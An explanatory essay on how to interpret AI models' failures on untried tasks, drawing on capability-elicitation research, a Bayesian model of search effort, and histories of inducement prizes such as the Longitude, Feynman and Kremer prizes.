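# What inducement prizes reveal about AI capabilities nobody has tried to reach

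## What it means for an AI ability to be untried

When an AI model scores zero on a task that nobody has prepared it for, it may be unable to do the task, or it may only need preparation.

The history of inducement prizes may help with this puzzle. An inducement prize is a reward that a sponsor announces in advance for whoever reaches a stated goal first or best. The British government offered one in 1714 for a way of finding longitude at sea, and a New York businessman offered another in 1919 for a nonstop flight between New York and Paris. Recognition prizes, such as the Nobel, reward work already done. Sponsors offer inducement prizes to draw effort towards goals that have had too little of it, so the history of these prizes is a rough record of what happens when such goals get more effort.

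Developers have worked very hard at getting models to write software but have put very little effort into many other abilities. From the outside, a neglected ability looks much like an impossible one. The difference matters most in dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help someone cause serious harm, for example through a cyberattack or a biological weapon. How much a low score on such a test should reassure people depends on how hard anyone tried to raise it.

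### Benchmarks, targeting and elicitation

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. SWE-bench, for instance, asks a model to repair real bugs in software projects and counts the repairs that pass the projects' tests. Targeting means deliberately working to make an AI system succeed at a particular task or benchmark. A laboratory would be targeting SWE-bench if it wrote thousands of practice bugs in the same style and trained a model on them.

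Elicitation means getting the best performance on a task out of a given model. Sometimes one sentence in the prompt is enough. In an example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), models abruptly got better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. At other times elicitation is closer to debugging. The program that runs the test may cut off the instructions before they reach the model, or the model may submit an answer without checking it, with most of its budget unused. A score of zero caused by either fault is weak evidence about what the model can do.

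A lot of elicitation goes into the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, is a harness with a Claude model inside it. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) lists four necessary parts: a loop in which the model reasons, acts and observes the result; an interface to tools; a way to manage what enters the model's limited context; and controls that work even if the model doesn't follow instructions. Engineers also use "harness" for the software that runs a benchmark and scores the results. De Macedo separates the two by timing, since the agent's harness acts during the work and the scoring software acts after it.

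The elicitation gap is the difference between the score an evaluation reports and the score the same model reaches with more skilled effort. Readers can seldom judge its size, because published work often leaves out the settings used. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, audited 18,574 papers from 2022 to 2026 that evaluate language models. Among full-text articles on models with a reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem at length before answering, only 21.2% disclosed whether that mode was on. They also estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than about the specific models tested.

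The median paper also tested a model 10.45 points behind the best one available, on an index where Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. That figure is uncertain because most papers do not state when the tests took place, so Gringras and Salahshoor often had to infer the date. Among the 746 papers that did state it, the median lag was only 3.52 points. They also did not rerun any of the tests on newer models. Their audit gives good reason to distrust a bare "AI cannot do this", but it does not show how many such claims are false.

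### Latent, trainable and absent abilities

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed were it to "try". On this definition, a model can have an ability it has never shown. In practice, the people who write the prompt, build the harness and choose the training data do most of the trying. An ability is untried if those people have not yet done much work on it, and it may turn out to be latent, trainable or absent.

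A latent capability is something an existing model can do when someone prompts, equips or samples it well, but does not show in ordinary use. It is confirmed when the same model succeeds repeatably with no further training. In *The Master Key Hypothesis*, Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) produced a clear example with two open Qwen models. They recorded the larger model's internal activity with and without step-by-step prompting and calculated the difference. They then translated that difference into the smaller model's internal representation and added it while the smaller model was answering questions. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 8.0% to 20.1%, slightly above the 18.2% of a sibling that had extra training in following instructions and a step-by-step prompt. The smaller model still failed about four problems in five, so the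 experiment shows a latent ability on some of the problems but does not settle whether the model could solve the rest.

Repeated sampling can uncover latent abilities too. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts tasks by the probability that a model solves them within a fixed computing budget, from effectively impossible, through occasional success, to reliable. If a task in the middle has a 2% chance of success per attempt, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but a hundred independent attempts will include at least one success with probability 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. The model already had the ability if something can pick out the correct answer, as a test suite can for software.

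A trainable capability is something an existing model cannot do, but which a well-resourced laboratory could add by further training within about a year. To classify an ability this way, one would want to see the model fail under serious elicitation and then succeed after such training. Outsiders rarely see this, because laboratories usually release a successor that can do the task but also differs from the old model in size, data and much else.

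An absent capability is one that existing models lack and that modest further training would not give them. The only possible evidence of absence is repeated failure, in which skilled people tried to elicit the ability, a laboratory spent much of a year training for it, and the model still could not do the task. Any verdict of "absent" is therefore provisional and should be dated.

The line between latent and trainable is blurrier than these definitions suggest. Balasubramanian and colleagues cite evidence that reinforcement learning, a common method of further training that rewards a model for good answers, mostly makes the model favour successful lines of reasoning it could already produce. If so, some training is a form of elicitation. Their scheme has only two categories, latent and absent, and counts any ability that needs explicit training as absent. That would be too coarse for judging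 risk, because it groups abilities that a rich laboratory could soon add with abilities that nobody knows how to produce.

### Feasible, whether or not anyone bothers

The same distinction comes up in surveys of AI researchers. In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed researchers about future progress, according to the *FAQ* on its methods. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. One part covered 39 tasks, from folding laundry to fine-tuning a language model without human help. Each respondent estimated when four of these tasks would become feasible, which gave about 250 estimates per task.

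The question counts a task as "feasible" if any of the laboratories with the most resources could "implement" it within a year, supposing they wanted to. It adds, "Ignore the question of whether they would choose to."

Latent abilities meet this standard immediately, since the laboratory needs only a better prompt or harness. Trainable abilities also meet it, because the wording allows the laboratory about a year of work. Absent abilities generally do not. The survey's "feasible" therefore covers both latent and trainable abilities, and a forecast that a task will be feasible by 2028 could be correct even if nobody has seen an AI do it by then. A few tasks could also count as feasible although no existing model could learn them with modest further training, because "implement" allows a laboratory to build a specialised system from scratch.

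*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), another survey of machine-learning researchers, used a different standard, asking when milestones would be "achieved and made public". Under that wording, an ability that nobody demonstrates never counts as achieved, however easy it would have been. The time between a task becoming feasible and someone publicly doing it is a measure of neglect.

### Why prizes might be evidence

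A prize is like a crude experiment to test whether a goal remains unmet because few people have worked on it. A sponsor offers a reward for reaching such a goal, and the record shows how long it took someone to succeed, or that nobody did. If neglected goals were usually reached within a year or two of the announcement, that would suggest that lack of effort had been the main obstacle, whereas waits of several decades would suggest that something else was missing.

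The experiment has no control group, though. Sponsors presumably pick goals they think somebody can reach, the surrounding technology improves while the prize stands open, and the eventual winner might have done the work anyway. Prizes also differ in how much they require. Windham, in *A Taxonomy of Technology Prizes and Contests*, distinguishes prizes for new inventions from prizes for new applications of existing technology. The longitude prize required an invention, since no reliable method was close at hand. Most of the early aviation prizes were for doing new things with existing aeroplanes. In AI terms, the longitude problem looks more like an absent ability and the aviation goals more like latent or trainable ones.

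The dataset that comes closest to the purpose is AI Impacts' *Outcomes of inducement prizes* (2022). It includes only prizes for well-specified goals that people reach mainly through intellectual or technological progress, and the sponsor had to announce the prize, with a specific sum, before anyone had achieved the goal. The researchers spent roughly 10 to 12 hours on the search. They tried to find out whether anyone had collected each prize, and whether the goal had been met in the intended time and for the original amount. They published a condensed table of eight rows in August 2022.

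| Prize | Years | Amount (millions of 2022 dollars) | Outcome as of August 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XPrize (six prizes) | 1996–2025 | 5–100 | 1 awarded, 5 ongoing |
| NASA Green Flight Challenge | 2009–2011 | 1.80 | Awarded |
| DARPA Grand Challenge (autonomous vehicles) | 2004–2005 | 3.10 | Awarded |
| Millennium Problems (mathematics) | 2000–2010 | 1.00 each | 1 awarded, 6 ongoing |
| Kremer Prize (human-powered flight) | 1959–1977 | 0.52 | Awarded |
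| Orteig Prize (New York to Paris) | 1919–1927 | 0.44 | Awarded |
| Daily Mail prizes (aviation) | 1906–1930 | 0.015–1.5 | "Other" |
| Longitude Prize | 1714–1735 | 5.72 | Awarded |

The table covers 18 prizes, excluding the Daily Mail row, which gives no count. Seven had a winner and eleven were still open. Open prizes are censored cases, meaning that nobody yet knows how long they take to win. Prizes that lapsed or that the sponsor cancelled are also censored, but the table contains none. The table is unlikely to be representative of prizes in general, because a search of 10 to 12 hours will mostly turn up famous prizes, and a prize usually becomes famous because somebody won it.

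AI Impacts acknowledges these limits. It labels the project incomplete and says it could not look into every prize that seemed to qualify. Even a prize listed as "Awarded" can be disputed. According to Windham, the clockmaker John Harrison solved the longitude problem but never received the prize money. The dataset is a reasonable source of cases but close to useless for estimating success rates.

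### How far a benchmark works like a prize

AI has few large cash prizes and many benchmarks, so much of the evidence must come from benchmarks. Like a prize, a benchmark sets a public goal and a rule for deciding who has done best, and a high score brings a laboratory attention and customers. This usually leads to a burst of effort. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a regular cycle in which researchers introduce benchmarks, improve on them, game them and saturate them, which means pushing scores so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates good models from better ones.

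But most benchmarks have no finishing line and no payout. They resemble what Windham calls a best-entry contest, whose judges reward the best entry of the year however far it falls short of the ideal. Gaming is also a bigger worry, because a score can rise without the ability behind it, whereas flying from New York to Paris demonstrates the ability to do so. Scores can also rise without anyone targeting the benchmark, because models have become better in general, which makes it harder to attribute a gain to targeted effort.

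Benchmarks are better evidence than prizes in one respect. The record of a prize mostly covers its winner, while a benchmark gives scores for every model tested on it, including models from before the targeting began, so scores from before and after can be compared. The comparison is fair only if the harness and the elicitation are documented for each score, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* asks evaluators to document both.

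### Two expectations

People who work with these models disagree about what more effort would find. *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that existing models have many untapped abilities. According to the post, most of GPT-3's currently known abilities were unknown when OpenAI released it. Users discovered them over the following years as they learned to prompt the model and built better software around it. Companies meanwhile put far more work into the next model than into studying the last one, so they replace each model when it is only half explored. The post also argues that people habitually treat unknown abilities as if they did not exist.

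Several commenters replied that most missing abilities are missing for good reason. One argued that laboratories now train their models so intensively on a wide range of tasks that this training already draws out most of what is easy to reach. Another reported watching models fail, for instance on difficult bugs in unfamiliar code, seemingly because they lacked intelligence, and said a better harness would not have helped much. Claude Opus 4 reportedly scored 67% on SWE-bench with a minimal harness and 74% with a fuller one, a modest improvement. One guess was that using vastly more computing power on each answer might give the equivalent of 6 to 12 months of progress. There is also an economic reason to expect few missed abilities, since developers should soon find any that are valuable and cheap to bring out.

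These are practitioners' impressions from a forum thread that used GPT-5 as its reference point, and models have changed since. The two sides also disagree less than it seems. The sceptics mainly doubt that much ability is latent. One of them granted that reasoning models had shown there was a good deal further training could add, but was unsure how much of it remained.

The evidence on the sceptical side comes mostly from programming, where laboratories earn money and have tried hardest. In Project Vend, a Claude model ran a small shop, and Anthropic attributed many of its mistakes to a lack of careful prompts and suitable business tools. A commenter guessed that such projects receive less than a tenth of the harness-building work that goes into Claude Code. The economic argument is also weaker in areas like this, because it assumes that somebody profits from unlocking the ability. The commenter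 who thought the overall gap had been stable or shrinking since GPT-4 still found it plausible that a decent amount of elicitation could make models much more helpful to someone building a biological weapon.

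## How much a failure proves, given the effort behind it

Two people can see the same failed test and still disagree about whether existing models have many untapped abilities or few. Whether they should keep their opinions depends on how much work went into the test, and a short probability calculation makes this precise.

### A model of effort and failure

Let p be the probability, before anyone tries, that an ability is latent in an existing model. Let E be the amount of elicitation people then do, in any convenient unit, such as weeks of a skilled engineer's time. Suppose that each unit of work has the same chance of uncovering the ability if it is there, and call that rate h. A latent ability then stays hidden after effort E with probability exp(−hE). An ability that is not latent stays hidden for certain, since no prompt or harness will bring it out. Bayes' rule combines the two cases:

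P(latent, given failure) = p·exp(−hE) / (p·exp(−hE) + 1 − p)

The chance that the search would have found a latent ability depends only on the product hE. It is 63% at hE = 1 and about 95% at hE = 3. The table shows how a failure changes three different starting opinions.

| hE | Starting at 10% | Starting at 50% | Starting at 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (nobody tried) | 10% | 50% | 90% |
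| 0.1 | 9% | 47.5% | 89% |
| 1 | 4% | 27% | 77% |
| 3 | 0.6% | 5% | 31% |

If nobody has tried to reach a capability, the absence of a success shouldn't change anyone's estimate of whether it exists. A failed afternoon of casual prompting, which might have an hE of 0.1, should barely change that estimate. Lowering a 50% estimate to 5% takes a failed search that would very probably have succeeded if the capability existed, and even then someone who started at 90% can reasonably remain unconvinced that it is absent.

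The formula covers only latent abilities, but when a failed search makes it less likely that an ability is latent, it becomes more likely that the ability is trainable or absent. Suppose the starting probabilities are 50% latent, 30% trainable and 20% absent. After thorough elicitation with hE = 3 fails, they are 5%, 57% and 38%, so the ability is nearly twice as likely to be trainable as before. The chance that the task is feasible in the AI Impacts sense, meaning latent or trainable, falls only from 80% to 62%, because nobody has yet tried training the model.

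### When the search itself is broken

The model's biggest weakness is that nobody knows h, and the search for Air France Flight 447 shows that a reasonable guess can be badly wrong. The aircraft crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, and two ships listened for the acoustic beacons on its flight recorders for 31 days without hearing them. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) describes a probability map of the seabed that the team later made for the French investigators. Using the same rule as above, they multiplied each location's probability by the chance that the searches so far would have missed a wreck there. They estimated that the ships had a 77% chance of detecting a beacon within range, so they cut the weight of every location the ships had covered to 23% of its former value.

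The wreck was in the area the ships had already searched. When investigators later recovered one of the beacons and connected it to a fully charged battery, they got no signal. Both beacons had probably failed, in which case the ships had spent a month listening for signals they could not have detected. The team had doubted the beacons and had also drawn a second map that assumed they were dead. The wreck lay in a high-probability part of that map, and a new search in 2011 found it within a week. Welsh (2014), in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"*, points out that the searchers would not have found the wreck if they had ruled the area out as already searched.

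A test program that cuts off a model's instructions is the same kind of fault, and it can make any amount of effort useless. Stone and colleagues allowed for this possibility when aircraft had found no floating debris for almost six days. That seemed odd, so they assumed a 70% chance that the aircraft search had been ineffective for some unknown reason. Similarly, if there is a probability u that an elicitation effort could never have worked, a latent ability goes undetected with probability u + (1 − u)·exp(−hE), which never drops below u. With p = 0.5 and u = 0.3, unlimited effort still leaves a 23% chance that the ability is latent.

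Checking the equipment lowers u, but more effort of the same kind does not. The team put the detection rate of its sonar searches at 90%, partly because the sonar had picked up objects as small as oil drums. An evaluator can likewise run the same harness on a comparable task that the model can certainly do.

The number of people who tried also overstates the effort behind a failure when they all used similar methods. By the team's estimates, each of the aircraft's two beacons had an 80% chance of surviving the crash, and the ships had a 90% chance of hearing a working beacon in range. One beacon therefore gives a 72% chance of detection. Two give 92% if they survive or break independently, but still only 72% if they sit so close that they survive or break together. Likewise, a hundred people who all try the same few prompts count for roughly as much as one. One attraction of a prize is that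 it may bring in outsiders with other methods.

### Present but almost never visible

Repeated sampling can reveal much rarer abilities than the one with a 2% success rate in the earlier example. Suppose an AI model has a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt. Its chance of at least one success is 63% in 1,000 attempts and 99.97% in 8,000, about the number of programs one ARC solution sampled per puzzle. This is the effort model again, with attempts as the unit of effort and h = 0.001. Researchers often stop at 128 attempts, all of which would fail 88% of the time in this example.

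A model's success rate varies a lot from problem to problem. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, gave 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, to Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model. It solved 10% of them in one attempt and 62% within 256 attempts. If it had a 10% chance on every problem, it would have solved nearly all of them within 256 attempts, so its success rate on many must be far lower.

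However, somebody still has to recognise the correct answer, and the 62% relies on an answer key. Without a key or a test suite, one can take the model's most frequent answer, but this misses many problems it sometimes solves. On the 30 AIME problems from 2024, 16 attempts produced the right answer at least once for 11 problems, while the most frequent answer was right for only 5. On the 2023 problems the figures were 8 and 3, and taking the most frequent answer did no better than a single attempt. There may be no easy way to check a business strategy, so a brilliant draft that appears once in a thousand attempts is of little use.

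Allowing many attempts can also make a model look more capable than it is, because some correct answers are lucky guesses. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, checked for this by reading the model's working on the hardest school-level problems it answered correctly. At least one attempt contained sound reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and for 5 of 6 hard AIME problems. They add that with an astronomical number of attempts, even random text would contain the solution. A claim that a model can do something "given enough attempts" therefore means little without a limit on the number.

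### Eliciting an ability or creating one

In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) define a model's accessible support as the set of behaviours it can practically produce on a finite budget. Further training counts as elicitation if it makes behaviours in that set more reliable, and as creation if it adds new behaviours to the set. They argue that both reinforcement learning and imitation of examples can do either.

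They use a standard formula to show how far elicitation can go. Write p0(y|x) for the probability that the original model gives response y to prompt x, and R(x,y) for the reward that response earns. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for drifting away from the original model, and β is the strength of the penalty. The distribution that best balances reward against drift is

q*(y|x) ∝ p0(y|x)·exp(R(x,y)/β)

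Training thus multiplies the original probability of each response by a factor that grows with its reward, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. If a correct response earns 1 and any other response earns 0, the probability of the solution that appears once in a thousand attempts rises to 0.27% with β = 1, 13% with β = 0.2, and 96% with β = 0.1. On a benchmark this would look like a new ability, although the model could produce the solution from the start. A solution with an original probability of one in a billion would reach only 0.002% at β = 0.1, and one with a probability of zero would stay at zero.

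Li and Liu distinguish four regimes, which correspond roughly to latent, trainable and absent abilities.

| Regime | Position of the behaviour | Corresponding class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstration-covered elicitation | The model already produces it reliably, and the training examples cover it well | Latent, or already visible |
| Tail reweighting | Rare, but it appears under repeated sampling | Latent, if someone can recognise a success |
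| Barrier-crossing discovery | Behind a chain of unlikely intermediate steps | Latent if a better harness is enough, otherwise usually trainable |
| Unsupported | The original model gives it no probability | Trainable if a year of new data and training would supply it, otherwise absent |

The match is weakest for barrier-crossing. Li and Liu say search and tools can extend a model's reach and so create a capability. But by the definition used so far, an ability that appears when an engineer adds a tool to the harness is latent, because the model itself has not changed.

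The boundary between elicitation and creation is mathematically sharp only where p0 is exactly zero. This is rare because, as Li and Liu acknowledge, language models give almost every sequence of words some tiny probability. In all other cases, the boundary depends on how many attempts someone can make. If a solution appears once in 100,000 attempts, a laboratory that samples a million times can expect to find it, while a hobbyist who samples a hundred times probably won't. Li and Liu present accessible support as a diagnostic idea with no single measure, and they write that "unsupported does not mean impossible forever".

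Missing information sets a harder limit. Yi Liu (2026) proves in *LLM Capability Limits* that if two equally common situations look identical to a system but call for opposite answers, the system cannot average above 50% on them, however long it reasons. Supplying the missing fact removes this limit. An evaluator who withholds a necessary document will therefore cause failures that are not evidence about the model's reasoning.

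### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning does more than make existing abilities reliable. If it does not, fewer abilities are trainable than it seems, and sampling an existing model many times would reveal most of what this kind of training could achieve.

The best-known evidence for the sceptical case comes from Yue and colleagues, who compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem, but the originals caught up and overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter original solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. Zhang and colleagues found much the same on AIME, where training doubled the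 single-attempt score from 10% to 20%, but both versions solved about 61 or 62% of the problems at 256 attempts. The trained model usually began its answers with "Alright", and forcing the original to begin with that word recovered 35% of the improvement.

An engineering report, *What Broke & Why* (2026), describes a similar test in which the original model solved 20 of 30 problems in 64 attempts and the trained model solved 19. The team cancelled a longer training run as a result. The test was enough to justify that budget decision, but it covered too few problems and training recipes (30 and one) to support a general conclusion.

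The best evidence on the other side comes from artificial tasks, where researchers can be fairly sure what a model has seen before. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, took puzzles in the style of Manufactoria, an old browser game about sorting robots, and rewrote them in a programming language of their own. On one family of puzzles, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved nothing in 128 attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because the model never produced a complete solution to reward. The team then gave partial credit for each test a program passed, and later went back to rewarding only complete solutions. The model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles for about 450 further training steps, after which its score rose sharply to nearly 100%.

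This casts doubt on the assumption that h is constant. A team that gave up at step 400 would have recorded a high-effort failure just before the breakthrough, and a team with the wrong reward might have failed on any budget. The pattern may be fairly general, since *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) derives a long plateau followed by a rapid rise from a mathematical model of training on tasks of mixed length.

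Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, went further and trained a small model from scratch on an invented grammar, so they knew all of its training data. At the two hardest of five levels, the model solved none of the problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts because it had learned to compress several familiar steps into one. But models that had seen few chains of these steps in their original training never developed the shortcuts reliably. The team got a similar result when they trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits. At four levels of rising difficulty, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 problems in 16 attempts, while the model before this training rarely succeeded in 1,024 attempts.

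Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, proposes reconciling these results by checking whether the original model ever produces a complete solution and whether it can carry out each step separately. Qu taught three small models two simple operations on strings of digits, then asked them to combine the operations. All three performed each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any of 150 combined problems in 64 attempts each. Reinforcement learning left two of them at zero and raised the third, Gemma-3-1B, to 48%. Gemma improved because it had solved 6 of the 2,000 practice problems at least once before this training began, as recorded in the training logs, so there were correct solutions to reward. The other two needed worked examples first. After 300 examples of combined operations, Qwen3-1.7B solved 75% of the test problems in one attempt, and reinforcement learning then raised that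 to 99%.

So a model that is ready for training and one that needs some teaching first can both score zero. The training method matters too. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a model trained with a standard method scored below the original model at 512 attempts, while the new method's lead over the original grew with the number of attempts. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) attributes many of the conflicting findings to how well the original model already suits the task.

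So failure under repeated sampling is weak evidence that an ability can't be trained. The experiments used small models and tasks that could be checked automatically, so they are a poor guide to how often training would work on a large model and a messy task. But laboratories can also use methods other than reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues found that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's worked answers, did extend the range of problems the model could solve.

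### Goals that somebody chose

The effort model needs a value for p. How often people reached neglected goals once a prize was offered is an unreliable guide to the probability for other neglected goals, because sponsors do not choose goals at random. They want goals that are hard but look reachable, since an easy goal needs no prize and a hopeless one attracts no entrants.

Imagine 100 goals that nobody has worked on, 20 of which are hard but reachable. A sponsor offers prizes for those 20 and for 10 impossible goals that it wrongly believes are reachable. Entrants win 20 of the 30 prizes, or 67%. If 65 of the 70 goals without a prize are easy and the rest are impossible, 93% of the 70 are reachable, but if only 10 are easy, 14% are. The prize record is the same in both cases, so we cannot use it to tell which case we are in.

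Many AI tasks have probably been neglected because they are dull or unprofitable, which has little to do with how hard they are, and many others because the people who considered them thought they were hopeless.

Benchmarks have a similar bias, since designers who want to tell models apart tend to pick tasks slightly beyond what current models can do. Qu cites research in which the gains from reinforcement learning depended strongly on whether tasks were near the edge of what a model could already do. If so, benchmarks concentrate on the tasks where further training works best, and their fast-rising scores probably overstate how much training would help on an arbitrary failed task. The training experiments are also selective. Sun and colleagues sorted their puzzles by difficulty and judged the easier ones suitable for training small models, while no model they tested, including GPT-5, could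 solve the hardest.

A sponsor's success rate is a particularly poor estimate of p for dangerous abilities, because evaluators choose those tasks for the harm they could cause. Prize histories are more useful for estimating h, because they record how much time and effort it took to reach goals that turned out to be reachable. But sponsors prefer hard goals, so this estimate of h will be too low for neglected tasks that are merely dull.

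## How famous prizes were won, and how long they took

The shortest wait among thirteen well-known inducement prizes was about eleven months, and the longest was half a century. The table lists when each sponsor made the offer, when somebody won the prize or the offer ended, and what the winner relied on. A plus sign marks a censored case, where the offer ended before anybody won.

| Prize and goal | Largest sum | Offered | Won or ended | Years | What the winner relied on |
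| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Longitude: finding longitude at sea | £20,000 | 1714 | Won 1765 (disputed) | 51 | New technology: an accurate marine timekeeper |
| Orteig: nonstop flight, New York to Paris | $25,000 | 1919 | Won 1927 | 8 | Existing aircraft technology, improved |
| Feynman: tiny motor | $1,000 | 1959 | Won 1960 | 1 | Existing hand tools |
| Feynman: tiny text | $1,000 | 1959 | Won 1985 | 26 | New technology: computer-controlled electron beam |
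| Kremer: human-powered aeroplane | £50,000 | 1959 | Won 1977 | 18 | Existing materials, new method |
| Sikorsky: human-powered helicopter | $250,000 | 1980 | Won 2013 | 33 | Partly new: very light carbon-fibre structures |
| Fredkin: beating the world chess champion | $100,000 | 1980 | Won 1997 | 17 | New technology: custom chess chips |
| Ing: beating a professional at Go | NT$40 million | mid-1980s | Lapsed 2000 | about 15+ | No winner |
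| Ansari X: private crewed spaceflight | $10 million | 1996 | Won 2004 | 8 | Mostly existing rocket technology |
| DARPA Grand Challenge: driverless desert race | $2 million | 2003 | Won 2005 | 2 | Existing sensors, new software |
| Archon Genomics X: fast, cheap genome sequencing | $10 million | 2006 | Cancelled 2013 | 7+ | No winner |
| Netflix: better film recommendations | $1 million | 2006 | Won 2009 | 3 | Existing computers, improved algorithms |
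| Google Lunar X: private robot on the Moon | $30 million | 2007 | Lapsed 2018 | 11+ | No winner |

Most of the older dates agree with a 2004 list by the American news site Today. The last column is a judgement made with hindsight, and a few of the dates are judgements too. Orteig's offer expired after five years and he then renewed it, so a table compiled in 1924 would have listed the prize as lapsed. Aircraft engines had become much more reliable by the time Charles Lindbergh won in 1927, in an aeroplane that the Ryan company had designed and built in about two months.

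### Two goals from one evening

The physicist Richard Feynman set two of these goals in one after-dinner talk at the end of December 1959. He offered $1,000 for a working electric motor that would fit inside a 1/64-inch (0.4 mm) cube, and another $1,000 to whoever could shrink a book page to 1/25,000 of its size in each direction and still have it readable with an electron microscope. Feynman did not expect either prize to go unclaimed for very long (Pease, 2011, *Feynman's incentive prizes*).

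Feynman was right about the motor. Inventors kept interrupting him in his laboratory to show him motors that were far too big, according to a December 1960 report in Engineering & Science, Caltech's magazine. In November 1960, an engineer named William McLellan brought a grocery carton containing a microscope, through which Feynman could see a motor of 13 parts that weighed 250 micrograms. McLellan had built it during two and a half months of lunch hours, using a microscope, a watchmaker's lathe and a toothpick. All of these tools existed when Feynman gave his talk, so the motor could already have been built then, much as an AI model can have a latent ability.

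Nobody won the text prize until November 1985, when it went to Tom Newman, a Stanford graduate student who had been three years old when Feynman made the offer. *Tiny Tale Gets Grand* (*Engineering & Science*, 1986) explains his method. Newman scanned a fine electron beam across a thin plastic film, then dissolved the exposed parts, leaving the first page of *A Tale of Two Cities* in a square 5.9 micrometres wide. The printer used a grid of 512 by 512 dots, each about 60 atoms across. Nobody could have done this in 1960 with simple tools such as a lathe and a toothpick, however long they worked.

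The technology may have arrived before the full 26 years had passed. German researchers were already writing with an electron beam in 1960, and slides by Pease (2006), Newman's supervisor, show their work as one of the first examples of "nanowriting". In his letter congratulating Newman, Feynman wrote that others had apparently made marks as small as Newman's, but nobody had tried to print an entire page. Newman also did not have to build a new machine. In an interview with Kornei (2016), in *The Beginning of Nanotechnology at the 1959 APS Meeting*, he said that the laboratory already had the optics he needed and that he worked out the basic approach in two days. Getting a legible page then took about a month of hard work.

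So the text was out of reach in 1959, and it became possible at some unknown point before 1985 without anyone noticing. The 26 years consist of a wait for equipment and a wait for somebody to try, but there is no record of how long each lasted.

The two winners' efforts differed much less than their waits did. Two and a half months of lunch hours is perhaps 50 hours of work, and a month of concentrated effort is perhaps 200. The waits differed by a factor of 26, mostly because of what had happened in the world before each winner started work. This matters for the model of effort and failure because h is the chance of success per unit of work, and prize histories nearly always record calendar years, which are a poor measure of work.

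### Human-powered flight

Henry Kremer, a British industrialist, offered a prize in 1959 for flying a human-powered aeroplane in a figure of eight around two markers half a mile apart. According to Vice's *Today Yesterday*, people made more than 50 attempts before a team led by the American engineer Paul MacCready won it in August 1977 with the Gossamer Condor. So many failures look like good evidence that the technology wasn't ready.

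A team could probably have built something like MacCready's Condor soon after Kremer announced the prize, because the materials were already available. MacCready's team used thin aluminium tubing, piano wire, Mylar sheeting and tape, according to Hackaday's *Retrotechtacular* (2015). Mylar had been on sale since the 1950s, and the other materials were older still. Postgraduate students at the University of Southampton built one of the first entrants, which flew in 1961, from balsa, plywood and aluminium with a nylon covering. It weighed roughly twice as much as the 55-pound Condor.

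What changed more was the method. Earlier teams built small, fast aeroplanes that handled well. MacCready started from a hang glider and gave it an enormous wing. The power needed to keep an aeroplane level is

P = W · (C_D / C_L^1.5) · √(2W / ρS)

where W is the total weight, S the wing area, ρ the density of the air, and C_D and C_L the drag and lift coefficients, which depend on the aircraft's shape and its angle to the air. The ratio W/S is the wing loading. An essay titled *Gossamer Condor* puts the Condor's wing loading at less than a fifth of that of any other human-powered aeroplane. If everything else stays the same, dividing the wing loading by five divides the required power by √5, or about 2.2. That is a huge saving when the engine is a cyclist who can produce half a horsepower on a good day. The cost is that speed also falls by a factor of 2.2, and an aircraft this slow and light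 cannot cope with wind. Earlier designers had treated that as a reason to stop adding wing. MacCready's team reasoned that the desert north of Los Angeles has plenty of calm mornings, and that the rules did not require anyone to fly in a breeze.

The flimsy construction also let the team repair or alter the Condor within minutes. *Gossamer Condor* (2020), a short history from MacCready's company AeroVironment, quotes his motto: "Find a faster way to fail, recover, and try again." A team that can patch a wing with tape and fly again the same morning learns much more in a month than one that must rebuild a wooden airframe after every crash. In the model's terms, MacCready raised h. The 50 earlier attempts had mostly shared one design philosophy, so together they provided much less evidence than 50 independent attempts would have.

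In 1973 Kremer also raised the prize from £5,000 to £50,000 and opened it to entrants from any country. According to Hackaday, the larger sum caught MacCready's interest, and the Academy of Achievement adds that he had taken on a debt while helping a relative whose business was in trouble. This is about the clearest evidence in these histories that prize money attracted the eventual winner.

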